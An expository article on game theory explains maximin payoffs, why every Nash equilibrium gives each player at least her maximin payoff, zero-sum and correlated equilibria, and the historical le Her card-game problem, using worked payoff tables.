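# Maximin payoffs, Nash equilibrium and the folk theorem

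## What is a maximin payoff, and whose payoffs does it depend on?

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on what everyone chooses, such as firms setting prices or countries deciding whether to arm. A player's *maximin payoff* is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing her own choice alone, so each player gets at least her maximin payoff. Results called folk theorems cover players who play the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. If the players care enough about the future, almost any combination of payoffs that the game allows can come about in an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than her minmax payoff, which is related to the maximin payoff and often equal to it.

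### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A *strategic game* consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over outcomes. An outcome is a list of every player's actions. Each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen. A player's *payoff function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Osborne (2000), in *An Introduction to Game Theory*, gives, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. They can convict both of a minor offence, but can convict a suspect of the major crime only if the other informs on her, or "finks". If both stay quiet, each spends a year in prison. If just one finks, she goes free and the other serves four years. If both fink, each serves three. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 rank these results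 from best to worst, and in each box the first number belongs to the suspect who chooses the row:

| | Quiet | Fink |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Fink | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Finking gives a suspect a higher payoff whatever the other does: 3 rather than 2 if the other stays quiet, and 1 rather than 0 if the other finks. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise her payoff by changing only her own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to fink, which gives each a payoff of 1, although each would get 2 if both stayed quiet. Osborne interprets an equilibrium as a steady state, in which people who have played the game often enough to know how others behave have no reason to change their own behavior.

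Some games have no steady state of this simple kind. In Matching Pennies, two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins a dollar from the second if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Whatever they show, one of them wishes she had shown the other side. But players can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each of their actions. An ordinary action, called a pure strategy, is the special case in which one probability is 1. If both players show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

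A player who faces chance compares strategies by *expected payoff*, the average of her possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The differences between payoffs then matter as well as their order. For example, payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 mean that the player is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin for the other two. If only the order mattered, the 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be replaced by 300.

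### Playing the same game again

In an *infinitely repeated game*, the same players play one strategic game, the *stage game*, in every period, without end. Before each period, they know what everyone did in all earlier periods. In the repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for the first period and for every history that might follow. No relationship lasts for ever, but the model can suit players who ignore the end because it is a long way off.

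Game theorists compare streams of payoffs using a *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next period counts as δ today, and a payoff of 1 in the period after that counts as δ². A player with δ near 0 hardly cares about the future, and one with δ near 1 is very patient. Players may discount future payoffs because they are impatient, because they might die before the payoffs arrive, or because money earns interest. At an interest rate r, the discount factor is 1/(1 + r), so at 7 per cent a million-dollar lottery prize paid as twenty yearly payments of $50,000 is worth about $567,000 on the day of the win.

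The discounted sum is awkward to read because it grows with patience. Multiplying it by (1 − δ) gives the *average payoff*:

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the player's payoffs in successive periods. A steady stream of 2s has an average payoff of exactly 2, so the average is on the same scale as the stage game. A suspect who gets 3 once and then 1 for ever has an average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. At δ = 0.9 that is 1.2.

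The size of the payoffs matters here too. With the payoffs above, two patient players would rather both keep quiet for two rounds, which gives each of them 2 + 2 = 4, than take turns betraying each other, which gives each of them 3 + 0 = 3. If the 3 were a 5, they would rather take turns, although a single round would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The most a player can guarantee

Suppose that a player has no idea what the others want or how they think. She can still take each of her strategies in turn and ask how low her expected payoff could fall if the others happened to do whatever is worst for her. Then she can choose the strategy whose worst case is best. That is a maximin strategy, and the expected payoff in its worst case is her maximin payoff. The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* call it her security level. For player i, in symbols, it is

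max over αᵢ of [ min over α₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ],

where αᵢ is a mixed strategy of player i, α₋ᵢ is a list of mixed strategies for everyone else, and Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff.

The order of the two operations matters. The minimum is taken first, separately for each strategy she considers, so the choice by the others that is worst for her may differ from one strategy to the next. In a bargaining game of Osborne's, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the two demands add up to $10 or less, each person gets what she asked for. If they add up to more, the one who asked for less gets her demand and the other gets what remains, or they split the money equally if their demands are equal. Someone who asks for $7 does worst when the other asks for $6, which leaves her $4. If she asks for $9, she does worst when the other asks for $8, which leaves her $2. Asking for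 $5 or $6 guarantees her $5, and no strategy can guarantee more, because nobody gets more than $5 against a demand of $5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Quiet can give a payoff of 0, while Fink guarantees at least 1. Mixing does not help, since any probability on Quiet lowers the payoff against a partner who finks, so the maximin payoff is 1. The equilibrium payoff is also 1, but the two can differ. *Non-Cooperative Games* uses the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or go straight. Both get 2 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. Yielding guarantees 1 and no strategy guarantees more, so the maximin payoff is 1. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver yields and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3. In the third, both choose at random with equal probability and each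 expects 1.5. All these payoffs are at least 1, as the first result requires.

In these games a pure strategy does as well as any mixture. Often it does not, as in another of Osborne's examples. A player chooses between the rows T and B while an opponent chooses between the columns L and R. Her payoffs are these, and his do not matter for the moment:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 6 |

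If she must pick one row, T guarantees 0 and B guarantees 3, so the best she can be sure of is 3. If she instead plays T with probability p, her expected payoff is 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p against L and 6(1 − p) = 6 − 6p against R. Her guarantee is the smaller of the two. As p rises from 0, the first increases and the second decreases, so the smaller one is largest where they are equal. Setting 3 + 3p = 6 − 6p gives p = 1/3, which guarantees her 4. Playing T more often than that lowers the guarantee, which is back down to 3 at p = 1/2.

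The 4 is an expected payoff, so in any one play she may choose T, meet R and get nothing. The guarantee also requires the opponent to choose before he sees which row came up. Knowing that she plays T a third of the time does not let him push her expected payoff below 4. But if he could see the row, he could answer T with R and B with L, and the most she could guarantee would again be 3.

Checking only L and R is enough even though the opponent can mix, because a mixture of columns gives her a weighted average of her payoffs from those columns, which is never below the smallest of them. With several opponents, it is likewise enough to check every combination of their actions. Finding a maximin strategy is therefore a *linear programme*, a problem of making one quantity as large as possible under constraints that are linear in the unknowns. Let t and b be the probabilities of T and B. The problem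 is to choose t, b and v to make v as large as possible, subject to 6t + 3b ≥ v, 6b ≥ v, t + b = 1, and neither probability being negative. The first two constraints ensure that her expected payoff is at least v against L and against R. A bigger game adds one unknown for each extra row and one constraint for each extra column.

### Only her own payoffs count

The formula for a player's maximin payoff contains only one payoff function, her own Uᵢ, so the other players' payoffs don't affect it. The minimum is taken over everything the others can do, whether they want to hurt her or help her.

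A player's Nash equilibrium payoff can also depend on her opponent's payoffs. Suppose her payoffs stay as in the table. If the opponent does better with L whatever she does, he plays L, she replies with T, and she gets 6. If he always does better with R, she replies with B and again gets 6. With other payoffs for him, both players mix in equilibrium, which can leave her with only 4. Her maximin payoff is 4 in all these cases.

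Her maximin payoff depends on every player's available actions as well as her own payoffs. If the opponent could not play R, she could guarantee 6 by playing T. A third row that paid her 5 in both columns would raise her guarantee from 4 to 5, while a third column that paid her 2 in both rows would lower it from 4 to 2. The calculation does not depend on his motives, so her guarantee would fall even if playing that column would ruin him and he would never choose it.

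It would be natural to think that a player's payoffs matter here in the same way as they matter for equilibrium. They don't, and a small change to the table brings this out. Add 3 to both of her payoffs in the left column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 9 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

Let q be the probability that the opponent plays L. In the old table, T's expected payoff minus B's is 6q − [3q + 6(1 − q)] = 9q − 6. In the new table it is 9q − [6q + 6(1 − q)], which is also 9q − 6. In both tables, T is her best reply when q is above 2/3 and B when it is below, so for any given payoffs for the opponent, the two games have the same equilibrium strategies. She gets the extra 3 whenever the opponent plays L, whichever row she picks, so it gives her no reason to choose differently. But her maximin payoff rises from 4 to 6. If she plays T with probability p, she now gets 6 + 3p against L and 6 − 6p against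 R. The second is never larger, so her guaranteed payoff is highest at p = 0. Her maximin strategy therefore changes from a mixture to plain B.

Best replies depend on comparisons within a column, which show which row is better for her given his action, and by how much. The maximin payoff also depends on comparisons across columns, because it depends on which of his actions is worst for her. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, points out that if someone proposes a list of strategies to the players, each can check her own part of it knowing only her own best replies. She needs the proposal to do this, but she can work out her maximin payoff without being told what the others will do. Neither task requires knowing the others' payoffs.

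### Le Her

The idea is much older than game theory. *On the Game Called Her*, a chapter of correspondence from the 1713 edition of Pierre Rémond de Montmort's book on games of chance, records an argument about a French card game between Montmort, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and two of Montmort's friends. A player called Pierre deals one card to his opponent, Paul, and one to himself. Paul may exchange his card for Pierre's, unless Pierre has a king. Pierre may then exchange the card he holds for one from the deck, but if he draws a king he must keep the card he had. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties. Players should obviously exchange low cards and keep high ones, but the correspondents disagreed about whether Paul should exchange a seven and whether Pierre should exchange an eight.

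Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, set out Paul's chances of winning, in parts of 5,525:

| | Pierre exchanges an eight | Pierre keeps an eight |
|---|---|---|
| Paul exchanges a seven | 2828 | 2838 |
| Paul keeps a seven | 2834 | 2828 |

Bernoulli reasoned from the worst case. He argued that Paul should exchange, because either fixed rule guarantees Paul 2828 and exchanging gains him more if Pierre chooses wrongly. Bernoulli also considered letting Paul draw a token from a bag, but insisted that the bag must hold equal numbers of the two colours, and judged this a bad choice. However, he had worked out Paul's chances only for hands in which Paul holds a seven. Over the whole game, an even bag guarantees Paul 2831, more than either fixed rule does.

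The solution came in a letter of 13 November 1713 from Montmort's friend Waldegrave, an Englishman living in France. If the bag holds three tokens for exchanging and five for keeping, Paul's chance is 2831¾ in 5,525 whatever Pierre does. The method is the same one that gave 4 in the earlier table. If Paul exchanges with probability p, he gets 2834 − 6p or 2828 + 10p, depending on what Pierre does, and the two are equal at p = 3/8. Bellhouse and Fillion's gloss, which makes the chance of exchanging 0.625, swaps the two colours. The gain over Bernoulli's rule is less than one win in a thousand games. Waldegrave also saw that Pierre could hold Paul to exactly the same figure by exchanging an eight five times in eight.

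Osborne and Walker (1996), in *A Note on "The Early History of the Theory of Strategic Games"*, credit James Waldegrave with discovering the maximin idea and with the first explicit solution of a particular game. Bellhouse and Fillion have since compared the signature on a letter to Bernoulli with those on legal papers in Paris and London, and found that the man was actually Francis Waldegrave, a brother of the first Baron Waldegrave.

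Neither Waldegrave nor Montmort thought that this settled how to play. Paul might do better than 2831¾ against a Pierre who played badly, but nobody could calculate how likely that was. In 1715 Montmort drew a distinction that still describes the maximin strategy rather well. In print, or aloud in front of both players, he would advise Paul to use the bag with three tokens and five. If Paul were facing an ordinary player, Montmort would privately give him different advice.

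Montmort described a game in which a father hides an odd or even number of tokens in his hand and his son guesses which it is. The son gets four écus for a correct "even", one for a correct "odd" and nothing for a mistake. If he says "even" with probability p, he expects 4p écus when the number is even and 1 − p when it is odd. At p = 1/5 both equal four-fifths of an écu, so he can guarantee himself that expected payoff whatever his father does. Montmort, who believed that nobody could say how either should play, was more pessimistic than he needed to be.

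Émile Borel took up such games in 1921. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928), John von Neumann proved that what Waldegrave had noticed in le Her holds in every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players may randomise, the most that one can guarantee herself equals the least to which the other can hold her. The Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken are not games of this kind, because both have outcomes that the two players would agree to avoid. The maximin payoff is defined in the same way for them, since its definition does not involve the opponent's payoffs. A player's equilibrium payoff in these games does depend on the opponent's payoffs, and her maximin payoff is only a lower bound on it.

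## Why does every Nash equilibrium give each player at least her maximin payoff?

A player's maximin strategy gives her at least her maximin payoff, whatever her opponents play. If her payoff in a Nash equilibrium were lower than that, she would gain by switching to her maximin strategy, so it would not be an equilibrium.

### The proof

Let α* be a Nash equilibrium of a game with any number of players, in which player i plays α*ᵢ and the other players play α*₋ᵢ. Let mᵢ be one of player i's maximin strategies and vᵢ her maximin payoff.

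1. Uᵢ(α*ᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(mᵢ, α*₋ᵢ), because in equilibrium she cannot gain by replacing her own strategy with mᵢ.
2. Uᵢ(mᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) ≥ min over α₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(mᵢ, α₋ᵢ), because α*₋ᵢ is one of the things the others could do, and the worst of those things cannot be better for her than α*₋ᵢ is.
3. min over α₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(mᵢ, α₋ᵢ) = vᵢ, because mᵢ is a maximin strategy.

Each player's Nash equilibrium payoff is therefore at least her maximin payoff vᵢ. Osborne proves this without using a maximin strategy mᵢ. In equilibrium, she earns at least what any of her strategies would earn against the others' equilibrium strategies, and that is at least the strategy's worst-case payoff. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at least the best of these worst cases, which is vᵢ. This argument also covers infinite games in which she can guarantee payoffs as close as she likes to vᵢ but has no strategy that guarantees vᵢ itself.

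The proof assumes only that a player replies as well as she can to what the others actually do. They need not be replying well to her, and may be spiteful, generous or confused. But if she is wrong about what they will do, a best reply to what she expects may give her less than her maximin payoff. A suspect who stays quiet because she is sure that her partner will do the same gets 0 if he finks, and her maximin payoff is 1.

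Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, use the fact that this guarantee doesn't depend on the other player's motives. In their model, players first commit to treating some payoffs as equal, as a seller might treat every price below a certain level as equally unacceptable. They then play an equilibrium of the game with these coarser preferences. An arrangement that gave a player less than her maximin payoff would not be stable, because she could go back to her true preferences, and every equilibrium would then give her at least that payoff, however coarse the other player's preferences were.

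Getting at least the maximin payoff is a much weaker condition than equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suspects each get 2 if both stay quiet, which is above their maximin payoff of 1, but this is not an equilibrium. Babichenko (2014) points out in *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* that a player getting less than she could guarantee can see that she should change strategy without knowing what the others are doing. She does need to know what they are doing to see that she has a better reply.

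Babichenko closes the gap by looking at several games at once. If we add to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the others' actions, like the extra 3 in the left column in the previous section, her best replies don't change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if we subtract 3 from her payoffs when her partner is quiet and 1 when he finks, Fink always gives her 0 and Quiet always gives her −1. Her maximin payoff is then 0, but mutual silence gives her −1. The same method works whenever another action would give her more than she is getting. If we subtract that action's payoffs, it gives her 0 whatever the others do, and her current payoff becomes negative. So if a theory of how people play permits the same outcomes in all games that differ only in this way, and never gives anyone less than she can guarantee, every outcome it permits is an equilibrium.

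### Four opponents for the same player

Take again the player who gets 6 from T and 3 from B when her opponent plays L, and 0 from T and 6 from B when he plays R. Her maximin payoff is 4. Here are four possible opponents, each with different payoffs of his own:

| His payoffs from L and R against T | His payoffs from L and R against B | Equilibrium | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1, 0 | T and L | 6 |
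| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | B and R | 6 |
| −6, 0 | −3, −6 | T with probability 1/3, L with probability 2/3 | 4 |
| 0, 6 | 2, 0 | T with probability 1/4, L with probability 2/3 | 4 |

As in the previous section, she gets 6 against an opponent who does better with the same column whichever row she plays. The opponent with payoffs −6, 0 and −3, −6 loses exactly what she gains. Osborne's example is the bottom row. In both mixed equilibria, the opponent plays L two-thirds of the time, because she is willing to randomise only if T and B give her the same payoff. If he plays L with probability q, T gives her 6q and B gives her 6 − 3q, which both equal 4 when q = 2/3. Her own probabilities differ between the two games because they must make him indifferent between his columns, which depends on his payoffs.

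No other opponent could hold her below 4. Whatever q he chooses, her best reply earns the larger of 6q and 6 − 3q, which is smallest at q = 2/3, where both equal 4. Since she plays a best reply in every equilibrium, she always gets at least 4 there. She can get much more, and both players can exceed their maximin payoffs at once. In the top row, for example, he gets 2, although the most he can guarantee himself is 1.

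The bound applies to her payoff when everyone plays the equilibrium, and her equilibrium strategy may not guarantee her maximin payoff if others deviate. In the top row, she earns 6 by playing T but would earn nothing if he switched to R. In the bottom row, her equilibrium mixture gives her 4 against his equilibrium mixture but only 3.75 against L. Harsanyi used the term "unprofitable" for games like the one in the bottom row, where players' equilibrium strategies give them their maximin payoffs in equilibrium but don't guarantee them.

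### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a *strictly competitive* game, two players have exactly opposite preferences: whenever one prefers a pair of mixed strategies to another pair, the other player prefers the reverse. Their payoffs can then be written so that they always add up to zero, which is why many writers call such games zero-sum. It is not enough that the players rank the four boxes of a table in opposite orders. Osborne gives this example:

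| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 0, 5 |
| B | 1, 3 | 5, 0 |

She ranks the outcomes in the reverse of his order. But she is indifferent between (T, L) and a lottery that gives (T, R) with probability 3/5 and (B, R) with probability 2/5, since both are worth 2 to her. (T, L) is worth 1 to him and the lottery 3, so their interests are not opposed here. In the only equilibrium, she plays T with probability 3/7, which guarantees her 10/7, although playing T with probability 2/3 would guarantee 5/3.

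When the two players' interests are opposed, her equilibrium payoff also cannot exceed her maximin payoff. Unlike the lower bound, this result depends on his motives. His best reply to her equilibrium strategy is the one that makes her payoff as low as possible, so she receives her strategy's worst-case payoff, which is at most her maximin payoff. Since her payoff is also at least her maximin payoff, the two are equal, and her equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy.

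Conversely, any pair of maximin strategies in a finite two-player zero-sum game is an equilibrium. By von Neumann's theorem, there is a single number, the *value* of the game, that one player can guarantee herself and her opponent can stop her from exceeding. If both play maximin strategies, hers ensures that she gets at least the value and his ensures that she gets no more, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. It follows that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and that equilibria are interchangeable: her strategy from one and his from another also form an equilibrium.

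*Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) offers two interpretations of maximin play. A player may be a pessimist who always plans for the worst, or she may reason that her opponent will anticipate her choice and respond in the way that is best for him. In a strictly competitive game, both interpretations lead her to the same choice, because what is best for him is worst for her.

Guessing Morra, an exercise in Osborne, illustrates this. Each player holds up one or two fingers while guessing the total. If exactly one guesses correctly, the other pays her the total in dollars. Otherwise no money changes hands. The players are in identical positions, so the value must be 0, and the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee at least 0.

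Suppose that she always guesses three, showing one finger with probability b and two with probability c = 1 − b. If her opponent shows one and guesses two, he loses $3 when she shows two and wins $2 when she shows one, so she needs 3c ≥ 2b to stop him from winning on average. If he shows two and guesses four, he loses $3 when she shows one and wins $4 when she shows two, so she also needs 3b ≥ 4c. Both conditions hold when b is between 4/7 and 3/5. None of his other strategies wins on average against her, and working through her other strategies shows that playing any of them with positive probability would let him win on average. So there are infinitely many equilibria, and it makes no difference which of them either player has in mind. Two players who always showed one finger and guessed two would also break even every time, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could win $3 by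 showing two and guessing three instead.

Because the equilibrium payoff in a strictly competitive game is the maximin payoff, it changes in the same way. Raising some of her payoffs cannot make any of her worst cases worse, so as long as the game stays strictly competitive it cannot hurt her. Taking away one of her actions cannot help her. In other games it can:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
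| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

T is always better for her than B, so she plays T, he replies with R, and she gets 1. If she could not play T, he would expect B and play L, and she would get 2, even though her maximin payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

### Strategies from different equilibria

Games that are not strictly competitive can have equilibria that do not mix. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, use the story of two people who want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the wrong composer in company than the right one alone:

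| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

There are three equilibria. Both can choose Bach, both can choose Stravinsky, or each can choose their own favorite with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. Each player's maximin payoff is also 2/3. She secures hers by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, which gives her an expected payoff of 2 × 1/3 if he chooses Bach and 1 × 2/3 if he chooses Stravinsky.

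Now suppose that each plays a strategy from one of the equilibria, but not necessarily the same one:

| | He chooses Bach | He chooses Stravinsky | He mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| She chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2/3, 4/3 |
| She mixes | 4/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

The equilibria lie on the diagonal. Four of the six other combinations leave at least one player with less than 2/3, although each player's strategy is part of some equilibrium. If she goes to Bach and he goes to Stravinsky, both get nothing. The proof does not apply here because neither is playing a best response to the other.

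Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that a player with several maximin strategies can use any of them and still be sure of her maximin payoff, whichever strategy the other player picks. With equilibrium strategies, she can be sure of it only if both players coordinate on the same equilibrium. This is a reasonable assumption about a couple who have been going to concerts for years, the kind of steady state Osborne has in mind. It is a strong assumption about two strangers choosing for the first time, so the bound gives them little assurance.

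### Equilibria that are only approximate

An *ε-equilibrium* is a list of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only her own strategy, where ε is some small number. The same proof shows that each player gets at least vᵢ − ε, because her payoff is at most ε below what her maximin strategy would earn against the same opponents.

In an ε-equilibrium, a player's payoff can fall short of her maximin payoff by as much as ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one suspect always finks, while the other stays quiet with probability ε and finks otherwise. The first has no better reply, and the second would gain exactly ε by always finking. This is an ε-equilibrium in which the second suspect, whose maximin payoff is 1, gets only 1 − ε.

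The weaker bound matters because in some games nothing better is available. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, study endless games in which the players' actions also affect the state in which they act next. For every ε above zero, each player has a strategy that secures her maximin payoff to within ε, both at the start and after any later history, but such a strategy does not always exist when ε is zero. They state the bound for ε-equilibria in a slightly stronger form, replacing the maximin payoff with the minmax payoff, which is at least as high. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as she can.

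### Equilibria with shared signals

So far the players have randomised independently. The couple could instead toss a coin and both go to Bach if it lands heads and to Stravinsky if it lands tails. Neither would want to break the arrangement after seeing the coin, and each would have an expected payoff of 1.5. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a random device picks a list of actions and tells each player only her own part, and each player does best by following her recommendation if the others follow theirs.

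The bound holds here by the same argument. A player can ignore the device and play her maximin strategy while the others follow their recommendations. That strategy gives her at least vᵢ against every combination of their actions, so it also gives her at least vᵢ on average, however their recommendations are linked. Since following the device is at least as good as ignoring it, she gets at least vᵢ. The argument also works after each recommendation, so her expected payoff is at least vᵢ whichever one she receives.

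In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, she must decide whether to follow the device before it tells her anything. As Seven (2026) explains in *Correlated optimin*, she compares following the device only with committing to a fixed action in advance. This guarantees her at least her maximin payoff on average, but not after every recommendation. For example, in rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, her maximin payoff is 0. Suppose a device chooses with equal probability between rock for her and paper for him, paper for her and rock for him, and scissors for both. She expects 0 if she agrees to follow it, and also 0 if she plays any fixed action instead, because he is equally likely to play each of the three. The same is true for him. But if the device then tells her to play rock, she knows that following it will give her −1, which is less than her maximin payoff.

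In this game, both players get exactly their maximin payoffs. Seven proves that this holds in every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. One player gets at least her maximin payoff v and the other gets at least his, −v. Since their payoffs add up to zero, neither can get more. The same reasoning covers coarse correlated equilibria.

*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in these games, if each player ignores the device and independently plays her actions with the overall frequencies that the device gave them, the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, each plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time. An approximate version also holds. Suppose that neither she nor he can gain more than ε by refusing the device, and that she expects u from following it. Then no action of hers can earn more than u + ε against his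 frequencies, and no action of his can push her below u − ε against her frequencies. So when both play their frequencies independently, neither can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

This is useful in computing equilibria. Some learning algorithms play a game repeatedly and adjust until no fixed action would have done noticeably better in hindsight. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, so in two-player zero-sum games it yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. In other games, replacing the device with independent play at the same frequencies may not give an equilibrium. The couple's coin sends each of them to Bach half the time, but if he chose Bach half the time independently of her, she would do better to go to Bach every time.

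## If maximin guarantees as much, why play the equilibrium strategy?

One of the four opponents in the last section held the player to her maximin payoff of 4, although he was only trying to do well for himself. This is the full game, which is Osborne's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| B | 3, 2 | 6, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, she plays T with probability 1/4 and he plays L with probability 2/3. Her equilibrium strategy could leave her with 3.75, while her maximin strategy, T with probability 1/3, guarantees her 4. Similarly, he expects 1.5 in equilibrium and can guarantee it by playing L with probability 3/4, but his equilibrium strategy would give him only 4/3 if she played B. Osborne remarks that the maximin strategy seems preferable for someone who looks at the choice simply as a decision.

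Her expected payoffs against four things he might do are:

| | He plays his equilibrium strategy | He plays his maximin strategy | He plays L | He plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her equilibrium strategy | 4 | 3.94 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Her maximin strategy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always T | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Always B | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | 6 |

If she is sure that he will play his equilibrium strategy, every strategy gives her 4, so she has no reason to choose T exactly a quarter of the time. If she is sure that he will play his maximin strategy, she should always play T, which gives her 4.5. He could also get 6 × 1/3 = 2 instead of 1.5 by always playing R against her maximin strategy. Two maximin players are therefore not in equilibrium. But if both tried to exploit the other's caution, she would play T, he would play R, and she would get nothing.

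Her equilibrium strategy does better than her maximin strategy only if he plays L less than two-thirds of the time. But if she expects that, she would do even better by always playing B.

### When the two payoffs are equal

*The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games* (Holler, 1990) characterises which two-player games with two actions per player are unprofitable. *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for maximin and equilibrium strategies to have the same payoff in games with any number of players. When every player uses all of her actions in equilibrium, such a condition follows from a short argument.

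In an equilibrium where every player uses every action with positive probability, a player's payoff equals her maximin payoff exactly when she has a strategy whose expected payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. Let u be her equilibrium payoff. Each of her actions earns u against the others' equilibrium strategies, and so does every mixture, so she can't guarantee more than u. If one of her mixtures earns the same amount against everything the others could do, that amount must be u, so she can guarantee u. Conversely, if her maximin payoff is u, her maximin strategy earns at least u against every combination of the others' actions, and exactly u on average when they play their equilibrium strategies. Since every combination then has positive probability, the maximin strategy must earn exactly u against each one.

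In a game with two actions each, she has such a strategy unless one of the opponent's actions is worse for her whichever action she chooses. In Osborne's game, L is better for her if she plays T and R is better if she plays B, so she has one. In chicken, she is worse off if the other driver goes straight, whether she yields or not, so she has no such strategy, and the mixed equilibrium gives her more than her maximin payoff. Each concertgoer has such a strategy, which is why their mixed equilibrium payoffs equal their maximin payoffs.

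### The case for maximin and the reply

The stakes can be larger than in Osborne's game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven go back to an example that Harsanyi discussed in 1964:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 4/5 and expects 1.5, but she would expect only 0.4 if the other player chose y. Choosing x with probability 1/4 instead guarantees her an expected payoff of 1.5. Harsanyi argued that in games like this the maximin strategy is the rational choice. Aumann wrote in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

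Aumann had already leaned this way with Michael Maschler. Sorin uses a game of theirs to test the best argument for equilibrium play. Nash suggested in his thesis that rational players might predict each other's choices from the game alone. If the game has only one equilibrium, the prediction must be that equilibrium, since any other would give somebody a reason to do something else. Aumann and Maschler's game has only one:

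| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In equilibrium, she plays T half the time, he plays L a third of the time, and they expect 2/3 and 1/2. Playing T a third of the time is just as good a reply to his equilibrium strategy, and it guarantees her 2/3, whereas her equilibrium strategy guarantees only 1/2. Similarly, playing L half the time is just as good a reply to her equilibrium strategy, and it guarantees him 1/2, whereas his equilibrium strategy guarantees less. A player who expects the other to play the equilibrium strategy therefore has no reason either to play their own or to depart from it. Sorin concludes that no strong argument supports the equilibrium strategies if the game is played once, and that something like a unique best reply would be needed to enforce them.

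In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) use examples to cast doubt on the usual advice to play maximin strategies in zero-sum games described by their rules rather than by a payoff table.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores whatever a player knows about her opponent. In Osborne's game, a maximin player would settle for 4 even if she knew that he always played R, even though playing B would give her 6. Maximin also couldn't be a public theory of how both players behave, because if each believed that the other would follow it, she would want to switch to T and he would want to switch to R.

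These arguments apply to different situations. Someone who plays Osborne's game once, against a stranger, has a good reason to choose the maximin strategy, since she gives up nothing she could count on. But a population of experienced players wouldn't necessarily settle on it. If the column players used their maximin strategies, the row players would eventually notice that T's payoff was 4.5, and would play it more often. The equilibrium is the only pair of strategies in this game that experience would give nobody a reason to change.

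### What people choose

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested both views by having people play two unprofitable games, each with three actions per player. The equilibrium strategy was riskier in one game than in the other. Many players did not choose their equilibrium strategies, which supported the critics of equilibrium, but players did not reliably choose maximin either. Neither theory accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game.

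It's hard to tell from a single choice whether a player followed a recommended mixture, so subjects in the laboratory experiment reported in *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* chose the probabilities themselves. They played an unprofitable game with two actions each, and both their probabilities and the resulting actions were far from the equilibrium and from maximin. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices well. In this theory, players are more likely to choose actions that pay more, but don't choose them with certainty, and each player's probabilities are a response to the others' equally imperfect play.

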